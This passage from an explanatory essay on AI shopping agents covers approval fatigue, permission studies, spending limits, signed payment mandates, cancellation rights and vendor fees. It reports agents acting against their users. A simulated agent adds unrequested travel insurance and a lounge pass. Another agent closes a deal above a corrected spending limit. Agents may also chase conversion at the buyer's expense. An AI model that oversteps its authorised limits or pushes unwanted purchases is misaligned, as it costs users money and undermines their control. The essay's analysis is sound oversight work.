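None of these figures shows whether people read what they approve. The best evidence comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. For a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

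Anthropic was explaining why it had made the automated check the default, so it had an interest in this result. Shoppers also approve far fewer things in a day than programmers do, and probably care more about their own money than testers do about a practice project. But if shoppers were equally inattentive, an approval screen before every order would stop only about 4 of agent A's 27 regretted purchases.

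People in a study of everyday tasks showed more resistance, but not to everything. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated agent handling email, travel and spending. The agent tried to add two purchases that nobody had requested. The table shows how many people approved them under three systems.

| How permissions worked | $12 travel insurance | $25 lounge pass |
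|---|---|---|
| User approved every action | 35% | 32% |
| A model passed risky actions to the user | 50% | 39% |
| User set rules in advance and chose "ask" for spending | 61% | 61% |

At least a third of people approved an unrequested extra in nearly every case. Yan measured whether an action went beyond the task but didn't measure regret, so some of these people may have wanted the insurance.

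Setting rules in advance seems to have helped little, since 31 of the 35 people in that group chose "ask" for spending, which only postponed the decision. If the other four had refused the insurance, the approval rate would still have been 54%. The groups were small, and Yan recruited extra people for this group later, so the exact differences are uncertain.

A user's frequent approval also isn't a reason for the agent to stop asking for confirmation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. It recommends that permission requests show how easily the user could undo the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that frequent, uninformative requests lead people to turn on a mode that allows every action.

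A shopping agent should therefore ask for confirmation less often and give more information when it does. A useful request might read: "This television costs $540 with delivery, and you can return it for free within 30 days. I couldn't find anything in the listing about how well it handles games. Do you want it?"

The developer can use a second model to decide when the agent should ask the shopper for confirmation. Shimizu and colleagues had a cheaper model check whether the product information answered the shopper's stated concern, and made the agent ask for confirmation if it didn't. Under the most permissive instruction, the agent asked 181 times, compared with 657 if it had always asked. The check also stopped every purchase where the evidence was weak. The product descriptions were short and artificial, and the missing fact was easy to spot, so the method may not work as well on real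 shopping sites.

The timing of confirmations also matters. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people worked with an agent on multi-step tasks. Confirming partway through cut the time they needed by 13.5%, and 81% of them preferred it. Some questions save more time than they take. For example, a shopper who says at the start that the television is for gaming saves the agent from comparing ten unsuitable sets.

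Constant supervision is harder to justify, because watching an agent shop saves little effort compared with shopping yourself. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for dark patterns in 14 of 16 tasks, but they often avoided them by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected. Several also found it tiring to follow the agent's plan and actions at the same time.

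A company can measure users' attention directly by putting a mistake, such as the wrong size, in a small random sample of approval screens. If a user approves the incorrect order, the company cancels it before payment and explains why. If most people miss the mistake, the screen offers little protection, even if the agent's confirmation rate is high.

### Spending limits and signed mandates

A spending limit caps the loss from a bad purchase without requiring the user's attention at the time. The models that Shimizu and colleagues tested nearly always stayed within the limit, buying an otherwise suitable item priced 20% above it in only 0.4% of runs. Below the limit, however, price hardly mattered under neutral or permissive instructions, and the models bought items at 90% of the limit about as readily as at 12%. A user who sets a $100 limit to be safe may therefore find that the agent spends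 $90 about as readily as $12. A monthly limit is useful too, because an agent that may spend $10 at a time can still spend $500 on 50 small orders.

The agent also has to check the limit when it pays. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a company that authorises $20,000 for server hardware and then realises it meant $10,000. The company corrects the limit, but its agent checked only once, at the start of a several-day negotiation, and closes a deal above the new limit. A final confirmation would have prevented this, and a cooling-off period would have let the company cancel.

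Payment protocols can record such limits in a form that other companies can verify. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses *mandates*, digital records with a cryptographic signature that makes any later change detectable. According to AP2's *Core Concepts*, when the user is present, the shop prepares a Cart Mandate with the exact products, price and destination, and the user signs it. When the user is absent, for instance because tickets go on sale at 3 a.m., the agent relies on an Intent Mandate that the user signed earlier, which sets the conditions for a purchase.

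Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol explained* describes how the newer version handles the second case. The user signs an open mandate with constraints and an expiry time. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a closed mandate for that order, and the companies handling the payment check the order against every constraint.

This protects well against some kinds of upselling. If the mandate covers only a printer, the agent can't add a monthly ink plan without asking the user. The mandate also gives an auditor a reliable record of the original request to compare with the order.

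A mandate doesn't show that a purchase was a good idea, though. An instruction to buy size 10 running shoes for under $100 would allow a stiff, narrow pair that can't be returned.

Mandates could also distort the measurement of regret. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of the documentation for a related commerce protocol, companies store mandates as evidence of the user's consent and may check them months later. A shop that can produce a signed mandate will probably win more disputes over charges, including some where the buyer misunderstood the terms. Buyers may then stop filing disputes, which would raise the kept-purchase rate even if they were no happier with their purchases.

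### Time to change one's mind

A right to cancel reduces l after the purchase, when the user knows more than any approval screen could have shown them. UK regulations from 2013 give online shoppers 14 days after delivery to cancel the purchase of most goods, and EU law is similar. Exceptions include custom-made goods and hotel bookings for fixed dates. US federal law gives online shoppers no general right to cancel. An agent can therefore take more risk when buying shoes from a British shop than when booking a hotel room, provided it tells the user about the right and helps them use it.

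A developer can also add a delay before payment. The agent might choose a non-returnable sofa on Monday, tell the user, and order it on Tuesday unless the user objects. The delay does little harm when stock is plentiful, but it would be a poor rule for a flight whose price could rise overnight.

In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. According to this guidance, a business is as responsible for its AI agent as for an employee, even if another company built the agent. The business should test the agent before release, monitor it afterwards and fix problems quickly. Businesses that break consumer law can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

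Two of the guidance's examples are directly relevant to regret metrics. An agent that handles refunds has to respect people's right to return faulty goods and to change their minds, so a company that rewarded its agent for preventing returns could break the law as well as corrupt its data. A service whose agent finds deals for customers should disclose how much of the market it searched and any links with suppliers, and this also affects agents that act for buyers.

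The CMA published a research paper, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), on the same day. One risk it identifies, according to the law firm Bristows, is that an agent pursues commercial goals such as engagement or conversion instead of serving its user. The rules are less settled in the EU. The European Commission calls its thinking on agents "preliminary", according to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*. In July, the think tank CERRE published *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026), a paper on whether EU consumer law is ready for agents that buy.

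### What the vendor should be paid for

A vendor won't keep a carefully designed reward for long if its income depends on the old metric. The table shows what a vendor would earn from 100 requests, each from a different user, under five invented fees. As before, users return 30% of the purchases they regret and 5% of the others.

| Fee | From agent A | From agent B |
|---|---|---|
| $3 per sale | $270 | $210 |
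| $3 per kept purchase | $236 | $194 |
| $3 per kept purchase, minus $10 per return | $124 | $142 |
| Subscription of $2.40 per user | $240 | $240 |
| $3 per right decision, including justified non-purchases | $207 | $267 |

A fee per kept purchase is better than a fee per sale, but the vendor still earns more from agent A. Customers never return most of the purchases they regret, and when they do return one, the vendor loses only its fee. In this example, the vendor earns more from agent B only if it must also pay more than $7 for each return. But with a $10 charge, the vendor is $13 better off whenever a customer gives up on returning something. The client should therefore keep control of the returns process rather than leave it to the vendor's agent.

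Paying for right decisions gives the best incentive, but judging whether every refusal or question was justified would cost too much. The client could instead pay a flat fee per request and adjust it every few months based on an audit of a random sample. If the two companies agree in advance on the criteria for each outcome, as Sierra and its clients do, they can write the audit into the contract.

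Retailers may object that they lose 20 sales per 100 requests if they replace agent A with agent B, but the effect on profit depends on what happens after a regretted sale. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the seller earns $10 on a purchase that causes no trouble and loses $30 on one that leads to a return or a lost customer. If 30% of regretted purchases have that result, the seller loses an average of $2 on each regretted sale and gains $40 from the switch. If only 10% do, the seller earns an average of $6 on each regretted sale and the switch costs $120. In that case the retailer has a financial reason to keep agent A and won't switch because of a better metric. Its customers need an agent from another provider, or rules that make bad sales more expensive for the retailer.

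A subscription is the simplest way for users to pay for such an agent. The provider earns the same whether the agent buys, asks or declines, so it has no direct reason to push a sale. But it still has an incentive to save money by searching less thoroughly, and to keep subscribers who have forgotten they are paying. If it also collects commissions or advertising money from shops, the subscription removes only part of the conflict of interest. An auditor should ask the provider to disclose all its sources of income and the share of subscribers who have used the agent in the past month.
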